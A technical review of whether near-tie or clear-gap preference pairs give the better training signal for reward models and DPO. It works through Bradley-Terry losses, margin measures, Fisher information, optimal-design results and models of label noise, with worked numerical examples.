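# Whether small-margin or clear-gap preference pairs give the more useful training signal

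## Preference pairs, their margins and the losses trained on them

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers of language models collect these pairs from human raters, or from other models acting as judges, and use them late in training to teach a model which answers are better. A large collection holds hundreds of thousands of pairs, and the gap in quality between the two responses varies a good deal from pair to pair. Suppose the prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the chosen response is "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." The pair is a near-tie if the rejected response is "Ten minutes or so; put it in cold water afterwards," and it has a clear gap if the rejected response is "Eggs are a good source of protein."

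A developer who can keep only some of the pairs has to choose between near-ties and clear pairs. A near-tie may teach the model more, because getting it right takes a fine distinction, while the model may already know everything a clear pair could teach. But the label on a near-tie may be arbitrary, since a rater comparing the two egg timings might as easily have picked the other one. To decide which pairs to keep, we need a measure of the gap and an account of how training uses it.

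### From a preference to a loss

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a single number for its quality, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

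The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two egg timings differ in reward by 0.2, raters prefer the one with the higher reward 55% of the time. If the timing and the remark about protein differ by 3, they prefer the timing 95% of the time. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes neither figure, so only the difference between the rewards, called the margin, is meaningful.

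Some evidence suggests that scores fitted in this way follow the formula. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared models' score differences with how often the models agreed with crowdworkers. For models trained only on helpfulness data, agreement followed the logistic curve closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. These results support reading a margin as a probability on data like the training data, though they do not prove that a single number can capture human preferences.

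A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. To train it, developers minimise the following loss over their pairs, where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one and log the natural logarithm:

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 1.0, the margin is 0.2 and the loss is 0.60. A margin of 3 gives a loss of 0.05. A margin of −3, where the model scores the rejected response higher, gives a loss of 3.05. At a margin of zero, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

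In the older recipe, the finished reward model then serves as the target for reinforcement learning. The language model learns to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, normally its own state before preference training. A constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The optimum of that penalised problem has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives

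r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model assigns to the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, and Z(x) is a normalising term. Z(x) is very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

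DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response from −42 to −40 and lowered that of the rejected response from −45 to −47. Multiplied by β, these changes are 0.2 and −0.2, so the margin is 0.4 and the DPO loss, −log σ(0.4), is 0.51.

The gradient of this loss raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−margin). The weight is 0.40 in the example, and would be 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.95 at a margin of −3. Pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels therefore get the most weight, whether the model or the label is wrong.

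### Four measures of the gap

The true margin is the quality of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, where quality is whatever the labels are supposed to reflect. Nobody observes it directly. A pair has label noise when its true margin is negative, meaning that the response labeled as better is actually worse.

The reward-model margin is the difference between the scores a separate reward model gives the chosen and rejected responses. Papers also call it the explicit or external margin.

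The implicit margin is the quantity inside the DPO loss, computed from a language model's probabilities relative to those of a reference model. Before DPO begins, the two models are identical, so every implicit margin is zero and cannot be used to rank pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) avoids this by using a model that has already gone through preference training, with its earlier checkpoint as the reference. It then typically trains a different model on the pairs it selects. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model about to be trained, but drops the reference and divides each log-probability by the length of the response. Because the two papers calculate the margin differently, a pair with a small implicit margin in one may not have a small implicit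 margin in the other.

The sign of the margin matters too. Huang and colleagues define both of their margins as absolute values, while Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed number. A pair with an implicit margin of −5 is far from a tie by absolute value, but the signed ranking counts it among the smallest gaps in the dataset, below every near-tie, where the margin is close to zero. Such a pair is a contradicted pair, meaning that the scoring model scores the response labelled rejected higher than the one labelled chosen.

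The last measure is held-out validation loss, which Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) use in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* to measure difficulty, meaning how hard it is for a given model to learn a pair's label. They split a dataset randomly into halves, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute each model's DPO loss on the half it was not trained on. Three splits give six models, and a pair's difficulty is its average loss under the three models that were not trained on it. This method substitutes for a measure that takes more compute, the training step after which a model reliably ranks a pair correctly. The two measures had a correlation of 0.92 or 0.93 for each of the four models tested.

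A pair's validation loss is a function of its implicit margin under a model trained on the rest of the same data. A margin of zero gives a loss of 0.69, so if a pair's loss is higher, the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. The "difficult" end of a validation-loss ranking can therefore contain pairs whose labels disagree with the model's ranking, as well as near-ties.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same pair. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", the chosen response is "408" and the rejected response is "418". The figures below are invented but plausible.

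| Measure | Whose score | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True margin | Nobody can observe it | Large | Clear gap |
| Reward-model margin | A reward model sensitive to tone and layout | 0.1 | Near-tie |
| Implicit margin | A language model that is good at arithmetic | 2.5 | Clear gap |
| Validation loss | A small model that cannot multiply | 0.69 | Near-tie |

Real data show a similar pattern. When Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss, the three groups overlapped heavily in both their reward-model margins and the gaps between their GPT-4 ratings. Calling a pair "small-margin" therefore means little without saying which scores the margin comes from.

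The arithmetic pair also shows why similar wording is a poor guide to the gap in quality. "408" and "418" differ by one character, but only one is right. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains many pairs like this, including working code paired with buggy code in six programming languages. Answers can also be equally good with no words in common. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes the instruction "Name a color of the rainbow", to which "red" and "green" are equally good answers. A method that picks pairs by textual similarity is therefore not picking near-ties in quality.

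### Filtering pairs and buying labels

Choosing which pairs to keep can mean two separate tasks. One is filtering, in which the developer decides which already labelled pairs to train on. The label determines the margin's sign, so the developer can distinguish a near-tie from a contradicted pair, but any labelling mistakes are already in the data. Qi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both study filtering.

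The other job is to choose which unlabelled pairs to send to a rater. No response has been marked as chosen yet, so the developer knows only the size of the predicted gap and not whether the label will agree with it. The developer also has to pay for each label before seeing it, and the rater may get it wrong. When filtering, the developer can throw out a near-tie with a suspicious label, so a rule that suits one job can fail at the other.

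### The data and the tests

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is one of two datasets that recur in this literature. It contains about 64,000 instructions, each with four responses drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. These ratings yield about 340,000 pairs, each with a known gap in GPT-4's scores. Later experiments often keep only the prompts. The datasets that Huang and colleagues filter, for example, contain new responses sampled from the language models under study and preferences assigned by a reward model. Two papers that report results "on UltraFeedback" may therefore use quite different pairs.

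For Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers converse with language models and choose between two responses at each turn. Workers chose the more helpful response in most conversations, and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. This produced roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers left out comparisons with the weakest level of preference, so the data lack the pairs that workers saw as closest. They also kept no ties and gave every remaining pair equal weight. The labels are still noisy, as Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of a sample.

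AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are tests of the trained language model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer, so 50% means the model is level with GPT-4 Turbo.

Judges of this sort tend to prefer long answers. To correct for this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero to calculate a length-controlled win rate. Asking the baseline model to be concise or verbose moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. A selection rule that favours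 pairs with long chosen responses may therefore raise the raw win rate through length alone.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which uses 500 difficult prompts from real users. A judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, twice, with the order swapped the second time. The score is again a win rate. Both baselines date from 2023, so these scores are better suited to comparing training recipes on small models than to ranking current systems.

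RewardBench tests reward models instead. It measures how often a reward model scores the chosen response in a pair above the rejected one, so guessing scores 50%. For most prompts in RewardBench 2, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. Researchers still use both benchmarks; *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on each. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when language models were trained on their rewards. So evidence that a selection rule improves a reward model's accuracy is only indirect evidence that it improves the language model.

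Researchers disagree about which pairs to select. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues describe earlier findings as contradictory, with some studies favouring easy pairs with large gaps and others favouring hard ones. They conflict partly because advice to prefer large margins has tended to rest on a reward model's scores, while advice to prefer small margins has tended to rest on a language model's own scores.

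## How much a comparison can teach when labels are clean

The case for near-ties is strongest when labelling errors are not a problem. But a "clean" label can mean two things, and the value of a near-tie depends on which meaning applies.

"Clean" can mean that the label always names the better response, so raters label a pair with a true margin of 0.01 as reliably as a pair with a margin of 5. It can also mean that each label is drawn at random with exactly the probability the Bradley-Terry formula gives. Many labels drawn this way name the worse response, so they count as label noise. Statisticians can still call the data clean because the noise has the form the model assumes, and with enough labels the fitted margins converge on the true ones.

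*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) covers both noisy and always-correct labels by including a noise scale in the Bradley-Terry formula. The larger the scale, the less the labels depend on the difference in reward. If the scale divides the margin, then with a margin of 0.2, a scale of 1 gives labels that favor the better response 55% of the time. A scale of 0.1 raises this to 88%, and at 0.01 the labels are practically always right. Always-correct labels are therefore the limit of noisy labels as the scale approaches zero.

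### When the better response always wins

Suppose raters like an answer to include a worked example but dislike extra length, and a developer wants to know how many extra words they will accept to get one. Each pair consists of an answer with a worked example and an answer that is x words shorter and has no example. Raters choose the longer answer if x is below some threshold t, and the shorter one if x is above it. The developer knows only that t is between 0 and 1,024.

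With binary search, a label at x = 512 shows which half of the range contains t, a second label in the middle of that half shows which quarter, and ten labels narrow t down to a single word. If the developer picks lengths at random instead, the distance between the closest tested lengths on either side of t averages about 2,048/n words after n labels, so narrowing it to one word takes around 2,000 labels. In general, to reach an error of e, measured as a fraction of the range, binary search needs about log₂(1/e) labels and random querying needs on the order of 1/e.

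As the search closes in on t, it moves to pairs with smaller and smaller true margins. It can skip the clear pairs because earlier answers already imply their labels. For example, raters who accept 512 extra words will also accept 100. The same is true when filtering pairs that already have labels. Given 2,000 randomly chosen labeled pairs, the developer could keep only the closest pair on each side of the threshold and delete the other 1,998 without losing any information about t.

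*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) applies the same idea to objects that differ in several dimensions. Its algorithm adds objects to a ranking one at a time. It requests labels only for "ambiguous" comparisons, those that earlier answers don't settle, and infers the rest.

Labels that are always right show the order of two responses but not the distance between them. If raters prefer one response 95 times in 100, the margin is about 2.9 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If they prefer it 100 times in 100, any large margin fits. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show how this affects training when the chosen response always has the higher true reward. Widening the model's margin on such a pair always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, so the fitted margins grow indefinitely unless the rewards are bounded.

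Binary search also depends on every answer being right. One wrong answer sends it into the wrong half of the range, and later queries cannot correct the mistake. With coin labels, wrong answers are most common in the part of the range where the search makes most of its queries.

### Gradient weight, entropy and Fisher information

Three quantities appear in arguments that near-ties teach the most, and they are easy to confuse. The gradient weight is the factor σ(−margin) that scales each pair's update. Write d for the margin under the model in training. The slope of the logistic function at d is σ(d)σ(−d), so the derivative of −log σ(d) with respect to d is −σ(−d), and the chain rule gives

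gradient of the loss = −σ(−d) × (gradient of d with respect to the model's parameters)

Label entropy measures how unpredictable the label is. If p = σ(d) is the probability that the model assigns to the given label, the entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one bit when p is one half. Fisher information contains the product p(1 − p), which is the variance of a coin toss that lands heads with probability p.

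| Margin d | Gradient weight σ(−d) | Label entropy (bits) | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.045 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.045 |

Entropy and p(1 − p) both peak at a tie, but the gradient weight keeps rising towards 1 as the margin becomes more negative. Qi and colleagues justify selecting small implicit margins partly by stating that the weight is greatest at zero. In their next equations, however, it approaches 1 for large negative margins, a case they set aside by arguing that well-aligned data should not contain any. The weight therefore favours near-ties only in data without negative margins.

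A second gap in the argument is that Qi and colleagues analyse only the weight, while the size of the gradient is the weight times the sensitivity of the margin to the model's parameters. When two responses are almost identical, any change to the parameters moves both scores by almost the same amount, so the margin barely changes. The gradient is then close to zero even with a weight of 0.5.

A large gradient also does not guarantee that the model learns anything. Suppose the model's margin between responses A and B is d, while the true margin is d*. Raters prefer A with probability σ(d*), which moves the margin up with weight σ(−d). Otherwise they prefer B, which moves it down with weight σ(d). The average movement is

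σ(d*) − σ(d)

If two responses are truly tied and the model scores them as tied, each label moves the margin with a weight of 0.5, but in a random direction, so the movements cancel on average. A small model that cannot multiply also assigns a margin of zero to the pair of answers to 17 × 24, but raters choose 408 at least 95% of the time, so the average movement is at least 0.45 towards the right answer. Both pairs have maximum entropy under the model, but only the arithmetic pair gives a consistent training signal, because its true gap is wide.

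Fisher information describes how precisely labels pin down a parameter once the model is close to the truth. It is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood. With probability p the label is A and the slope with respect to the margin is 1 − p. With probability 1 − p the label is B and the slope is −p. The average square is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Clear pairs carry little information even though surprising labels get a high gradient weight, because those labels are rare. A label that contradicts a correct margin of 3 has a weight of 0.95 but occurs only 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time the weight is 0.05, so the average squared weight is 0.045.

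Developers want to know about the parameters behind the margin, such as the value of a worked example. If a parameter multiplies some feature of a response, and the two responses differ by x in that feature, then one label carries

Fisher information = x² p(1 − p)

After n labels with information I each, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(nI).

### Why moderate margins can beat near-ties

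Whether near-ties maximise this expression depends on what happens to x as the margin changes.

In the threshold problem, x stays the same. One answer always has a worked example and the other never does, so the difference in that feature is always 1, and the developer changes the margin by adding or removing words. The information from a label is 0.25 at a tie and 0.105 at a margin of 2, so near-ties are the best pairs to ask about. With coin labels, though, their advantage is only a constant factor, whereas it was exponential when the labels were always right. If 100 extra words lower the reward by 1, the standard error of t is 200/√n words even when every pair sits exactly at the threshold. That is 63 words after ten labels and 1 word after 40,000. Choosing lengths at random across the whole range takes roughly two and a half times as many labels to reach the same precision.

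Now suppose the developer compares answers of equal length that differ only in their number of worked examples, and that each example adds 1 to the reward. A difference of x examples then produces a margin of x, so the margin grows with the feature difference.

| Difference x, and margin | Raters who prefer the better response | p(1 − p) | Information x² p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
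| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 |

At a tie, both answers have the same number of worked examples, so comparing them reveals nothing about what a worked example is worth. At a very wide margin, raters nearly always agree, so a developer can't tell a margin of 6 from a margin of 8 by their labels. The most informative margin x lies between these extremes, at about 2.4. It maximizes x² p(1 − p), and setting the derivative of that expression's logarithm to zero gives x(2p − 1) = 2. To match the precision of 100 pairs at that margin, a developer would need about 155 pairs at a margin of 4, but about 750 at a margin of 0.5.

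The two calculations show a difference between two kinds of near-tie that the margin, a single number, does not capture. The two egg timings are tied because they differ in nothing that matters, so under clean coin labels the pair teaches almost nothing. A long answer with a worked example and a short answer without one may be tied because a large advantage offsets a large disadvantage. In that case, under the same labels, the pair is one of the most informative available.

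### Optimal designs for comparisons

Transport and marketing researchers faced the same choice decades before language models, because they too pay for every survey answer. In *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues derived the figure of 2.4 for surveys in which travellers choose between two options. Estimates are most precise when the options' utilities differ by 2.399, so that 91.7% of people choose the higher-utility option and 8.3% choose the other. This contradicted a common rule among survey designers that choices between nearly equal options carry the most information.

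Toner and colleagues tested the result in 1996 on staff at the University of Leeds, who chose between parking options that differed in annual cost, search time and daily walking time. In theory, the new design would raise the t-statistics of the three coefficients, a measure of their precision, by 48% to 106% over a standard design. Adjusted for sample size, the actual gains were 4% for cost, 24% for search time and 47% for walking time. The new design also gave much smaller coefficients and a worse fit to the answers than the standard design, which they read as a sign of more response error. They suggest that people may not have taken the more extreme options seriously.

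The smaller coefficients also mean that the pairs did not have the intended margin. One pair designed to differ by 2.6 in utility differs by only 0.6 under the estimated coefficients. Building pairs with a margin of 2.4 requires knowing the parameters that the survey is supposed to measure.

Huber and Zwerina (1996) found in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs* that a designer with reasonable prior estimates of the coefficients can build more efficient surveys by making the options in each choice more equal in utility. This seems to be the opposite conclusion, but the formula is consistent with both results. If the designer can balance the utilities while keeping the options far apart in their features, p(1 − p) rises and x² does not fall. But if the only way to balance them is to make the options more alike, the loss in x² outweighs the gain in p(1 − p).

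Graßhoff and Schwabe (2006), in *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model*, showed that the structure of the best design changes considerably with the unknown parameters. They proposed "maximin efficient" designs, which are somewhat less precise in the best case but perform well whatever the parameters are.

Near-ties do best when each item has its own reward and no features link the items, because there is then no feature difference to shrink. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) represents items as dots and comparisons as lines between them. It proves that when a design uses the minimum number of distinct comparisons, the best design is always a path, meaning a single chain through all the items. The criterion is D-optimality, which maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix and so minimises the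 volume of joint uncertainty about the parameters.

For a chain, that determinant is proportional to the product of the p(1 − p) values along it. With three responses whose rewards are 0, 2 and 4, comparing neighbours gives 0.105 × 0.105, or about 0.011. Comparing the worst response with each of the other two gives 0.105 × 0.018, or about 0.002. The best chain therefore links each response to those closest to it in reward. Reward models differ from this setup because they score responses through features that many responses share.

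### Fisher information in reward models

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, brought this theory to language models. A reward model's last layer multiplies a vector of features by a vector of weights, so if the features are taken as given, the Bradley-Terry model becomes an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. Writing φ₁ and φ₂ for the features of the two responses, the information in a set of pairs is the matrix

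I = Σ p(1 − p) (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ

For a single feature, this reduces to x² p(1 − p), summed over the pairs. Shen and colleagues conclude that a good dataset covers a wide range of feature differences and contains pairs of responses with "moderate reward differences". They liken pairs with large reward differences to a chess game between a champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the ability of either.

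Their experiments compared eight rules for choosing which pairs to label. They used prompts from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and existing reward models in place of human raters. In each round a rule could choose from about 20,000 candidate pairs, and the researchers then retrained a small reward model on all the labels so far. Four of the rules bear on margins:

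| Rule | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Entropy | Predicted near-ties |
| Maximum difference | The widest predicted gaps |
| Design matrix | Large and varied feature differences, ignoring predicted margins |
| D-optimal | Large and varied feature differences, weighted by p(1 − p) |

The D-optimal rule and a variant that takes account of earlier labels did best, ranking new responses more accurately for a given number of labels and varying less from run to run. The entropy and maximum-difference rules score each pair separately, so they can fill a batch with redundant pairs, and part of the D-optimal rule's advantage over them may come from choosing more varied pairs. The design-matrix rule is a better control because it differs from the D-optimal rule only in leaving out p(1 − p). Its weaker results suggest that the size of the margin matters once feature differences are taken into account.

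When Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, every rule improved, and the entropy rule improved the most. This result fits the distinction between the two kinds of near-tie. Responses to the same prompt often tie because they are similar, whereas responses to different prompts can have equal rewards and almost nothing else in common, so a near-tie between them is more likely to involve a large feature difference. Shen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

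Their method estimates p from the current reward model. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2025) consider the case where no such model exists yet, as when a user is new to the system. They prove that the squared error of the estimated preferences is at most a constant times the inverse of the Fisher information. Classical theory gives only a lower bound, so this result strengthens the case for maximising the information. Since p is unknown, they set it to one half for every pair, so the choice of which pairs to show depends only on feature differences.

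When they used this method to adapt an image generator to a user's taste, it needed fewer comparisons than random selection. However, the shortcut of setting p to one half overrates the pairs whose features differ most. Under their prior, p averages one half for every pair, but p(1 − p) averages less than 0.25, and the shortfall grows with the distance between the features.

### Learning the right order from few labels

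Fisher information measures how precisely a model learns its parameters, but developers often care more about whether the model ranks responses correctly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the observation that a model ranks a pair correctly if its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the true margin. An error that reverses a near-tie would therefore leave a clear pair in the right order.

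One experiment used synthetic data to test the effect of margins. Its 16 items had true scores between −1 and 1. In one condition the scores were evenly spaced, which kept the order of the items but widened the narrowest gaps. The model learned the order more accurately when the scores were evenly spaced, but this advantage shrank as the number of labels grew.

The experiment shows that an order is easier to learn when the items are further apart in quality, but it does not show that developers should select clear pairs. Spacing out the scores changed the items' true quality, and therefore how likely each label was to favor the better item. A developer choosing among existing responses cannot change their quality. Pukdee and colleagues also say that it is unclear how to measure or increase the true margin in practice.

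In another experiment, closer to the selection problem, they kept the true scores fixed and varied the quality of the rejected responses from very low to very high. Both extremes reduced what they call connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons in the training data cover the differences that matter in the test. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

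The experiment shows that crowding comparisons into one part of the quality range teaches the model little about the rest. To keep the labels consistent with the true scores, the researchers had to link the distribution of chosen responses to that of the rejected ones, so when nearly all the rejected responses are terrible, the chosen ones are too. Both extremes therefore consist mostly of near-ties, either among the worst responses or among the best, and the design does not support the conclusion that wide and narrow gaps are both bad.

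Real data suggest that coverage can matter more than the gap. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts. Training on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data gave an average learned margin of 10.8 and an accuracy of 74.0%. SHP, a dataset of human preferences, gave a smaller margin of 8.8 but a higher accuracy of 78.4%, and its connectivity to the test data was more than four times as high. UltraFeedback itself did best, with a margin of 11.3 and an accuracy of 82.2%, as expected when training and test prompts come from the same source. This is weak evidence about margins themselves, because there were only four datasets and they differed in many other ways.

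### What it costs to get a near-tie wrong

Accuracy counts every misordered pair as one mistake. If the goal is to produce good responses, each mistake should instead be weighted by the true margin, which is the quality lost by picking the worse response. When a user asks how long to cook an egg, mixing up two equally good timings loses no quality, but preferring a remark about protein leaves the user without an answer.

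The expected loss is the margin times the chance of getting the order wrong. Suppose a model estimates margins with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 1. At a true margin of 0.1, it picks the worse response 46% of the time, for an average loss of 0.046. At a margin of 2, it does so only 2.3% of the time, but the average loss is again 0.046. The loss peaks at 0.17 for a margin of about 0.75 and is almost zero at a margin of 3. Better estimates would therefore reduce the loss most on pairs with fairly small margins, but not the smallest.

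Near-ties also take many labels to settle. With coin labels and a margin of 0.2, it takes about 400 labels of the same pair before the observed preference is likely to be two standard errors from 50%. At a margin of 0.02, it takes about 40,000. Guessing would lose an average of 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so as the margin shrinks, the developer needs far more labels to avoid a much smaller loss.

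Work on ranking reflects this trade-off. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) studies how to recover a complete order from noisy comparisons, which requires telling apart even closely matched neighbours. Choosing each comparison based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number needed, but it doesn't remove this requirement. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) accepts a ranking with up to a set number of misplaced items. The hardest items to place are usually those closest to a boundary, where a mistake does the least harm.

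Mistakes do little harm only when the true margin is small. A reward model that is sensitive to tone and layout may score "408" and "418" almost equally, even though choosing the wrong number makes the answer wrong. Accuracy benchmarks such as RewardBench give the same credit for ordering a pair correctly whether the difference is trivial or important, so they can overstate the benefit of training on near-ties.

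A near-tie can still be worth labelling because it can help a model rank other pairs. Suppose one answer includes a worked example that exactly makes up for its 300 extra words. Ranking it wrongly against the shorter answer does little harm. But a model that has learned how much extra length an example justifies can apply this to an answer that uses 2,000 words on a single example, where the choice matters to the reader.

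## How labelling errors near ties reduce or reverse that value

The case for near-ties assumes that raters pick the worse response only as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. But raters also make mistakes that the formula leaves out, such as skimming an answer, misreading the question, or picking the longer response out of habit. These mistakes make every label less informative, and they may also cancel the advantage of near-ties, depending on which pairs they affect most.

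### Three models of labelling error

Write p for the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers response A to response B, and q for the probability that the recorded label favours A. In the simplest model, the rater forms a preference and the label then flips with a constant probability h, so that

q = (1 − h)p + h(1 − p)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the flip rate in most human annotation between 5% and 20%.

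A constant flip rate implies that raters mislabel pairs as often when they compare an egg timing with a remark about protein as when they compare two egg timings. The second model drops this assumption. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) keep the formula but give each pair its own flip rate, estimated from the lengths of the responses, how predictable they are to a language model, and the implicit margin. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels that record which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference, and simulates errors by flipping these labels more often when the two margins are similar.

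In the third model, the rater misjudges the reward difference d by an amount ζ before choosing, and so prefers A with probability σ(d + ζ). Suppose d is 2, so that a rater without this error would prefer A 88% of the time. A rater who overestimates d by 2 prefers A 98% of the time, and one who underestimates it by 2 does so 50% of the time. If both errors are equally common, raters prefer A 74% of the time overall.

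### When the clear pair teaches more

Take again the choice between a longer answer with a worked example and a shorter one without, where the feature difference stays at 1. If labels flip at a known rate h, the information in each label becomes

Fisher information = (1 − 2h)² p²(1 − p)² / (q(1 − q))

The numerator is the squared rate of change of q with the margin, and the denominator is the variance of the label. With h = 0, the expression reduces to p(1 − p). The table compares no flips, a constant flip rate of 20%, and an invented flip rate that falls from 30% at a tie to 2% at a margin of 2.

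| Margin | Information, no flips | Information, 20% flips everywhere | Flip rate that falls with the margin | Information at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 30% | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.081 | 15% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.060 | 8% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.020 | 2% | 0.087 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.041 |

A constant flip rate increases the relative advantage of near-ties. Without flips, a tie carries 2.4 times as much information as a margin of 2, and with 20% flips it carries 4.5 times as much. In a clear pair, the size of the gap is estimated from how rarely raters choose the worse response. At a margin of 3, only 5% of them do, and a 20% flip rate produces far more labels favouring the worse response than these real choices do.

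The order of informativeness reverses when label flips concentrate near ties. A pair with a margin of 2 then carries more than twice as much information as a tie (0.087 against 0.040), and the most informative pair in the table has a margin of 1. This reversal requires a substantial error rate at ties. If 2% of labels flip at a margin of 2, a tie remains more informative until its own flip rate passes about 20%.

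An error in the reward difference makes near-ties less informative, but they remain more informative than pairs with larger margins. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the labels are roughly equivalent to accurate coin labels for a margin 0.62 times as large. Information falls to about 0.10 at a tie and 0.07 at a margin of 2. In the earlier problem where the margin grows with the number of worked examples, the same error raises the most informative margin from 2.4 to about 3.8.

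### When the flip rate is unknown

The formula assumes that the developer knows each pair's flip rate and corrects for it, which ordinary DPO does not do. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that DPO then fits a margin of log[q/(1 − q)] instead of the true margin. With 2% flips, a clear pair's margin falls from 2 to 1.86, a loss of 7%. With 30% flips, a near-tie's margin falls from 0.2 to 0.08, a loss of 60%.

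The ranking stays the same, because flips that are equally likely in both directions keep q on the correct side of 50% as long as h is below one half. The number of extra words that raters will accept for a worked example also stays the same, because q still crosses 50% at the same length.

If the flip rate is constant and known, a corrected loss removes the bias. The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* combines the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label:

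corrected loss = [(1 − h) × loss(label as recorded) − h × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2h)

Correcting every pair with the same flip rate can make the estimated margins less accurate when the real rate varies. Suppose a developer assumes that 10% of labels are flipped at every margin, but the real rates are 30% at a margin of 0.2 and 2% at a margin of 2. The corrected estimates are then 0.10, which is still too small, and 3.1, which is much too large. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating a flip rate for each pair, but their guarantee holds only if those rates are accurate.

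Not knowing the flip rate is a bigger problem for clear pairs than for ties. At a tie, q is 50% whatever the flip rate. But if raters favour one response 87% of the time, the margin could be 1.9 with no flips, 2 with 2% flips or 3.1 with 10% flips. The reversal in the table therefore overstates how much a developer can learn from a clear pair if they have to estimate the flip rate from the same labels.

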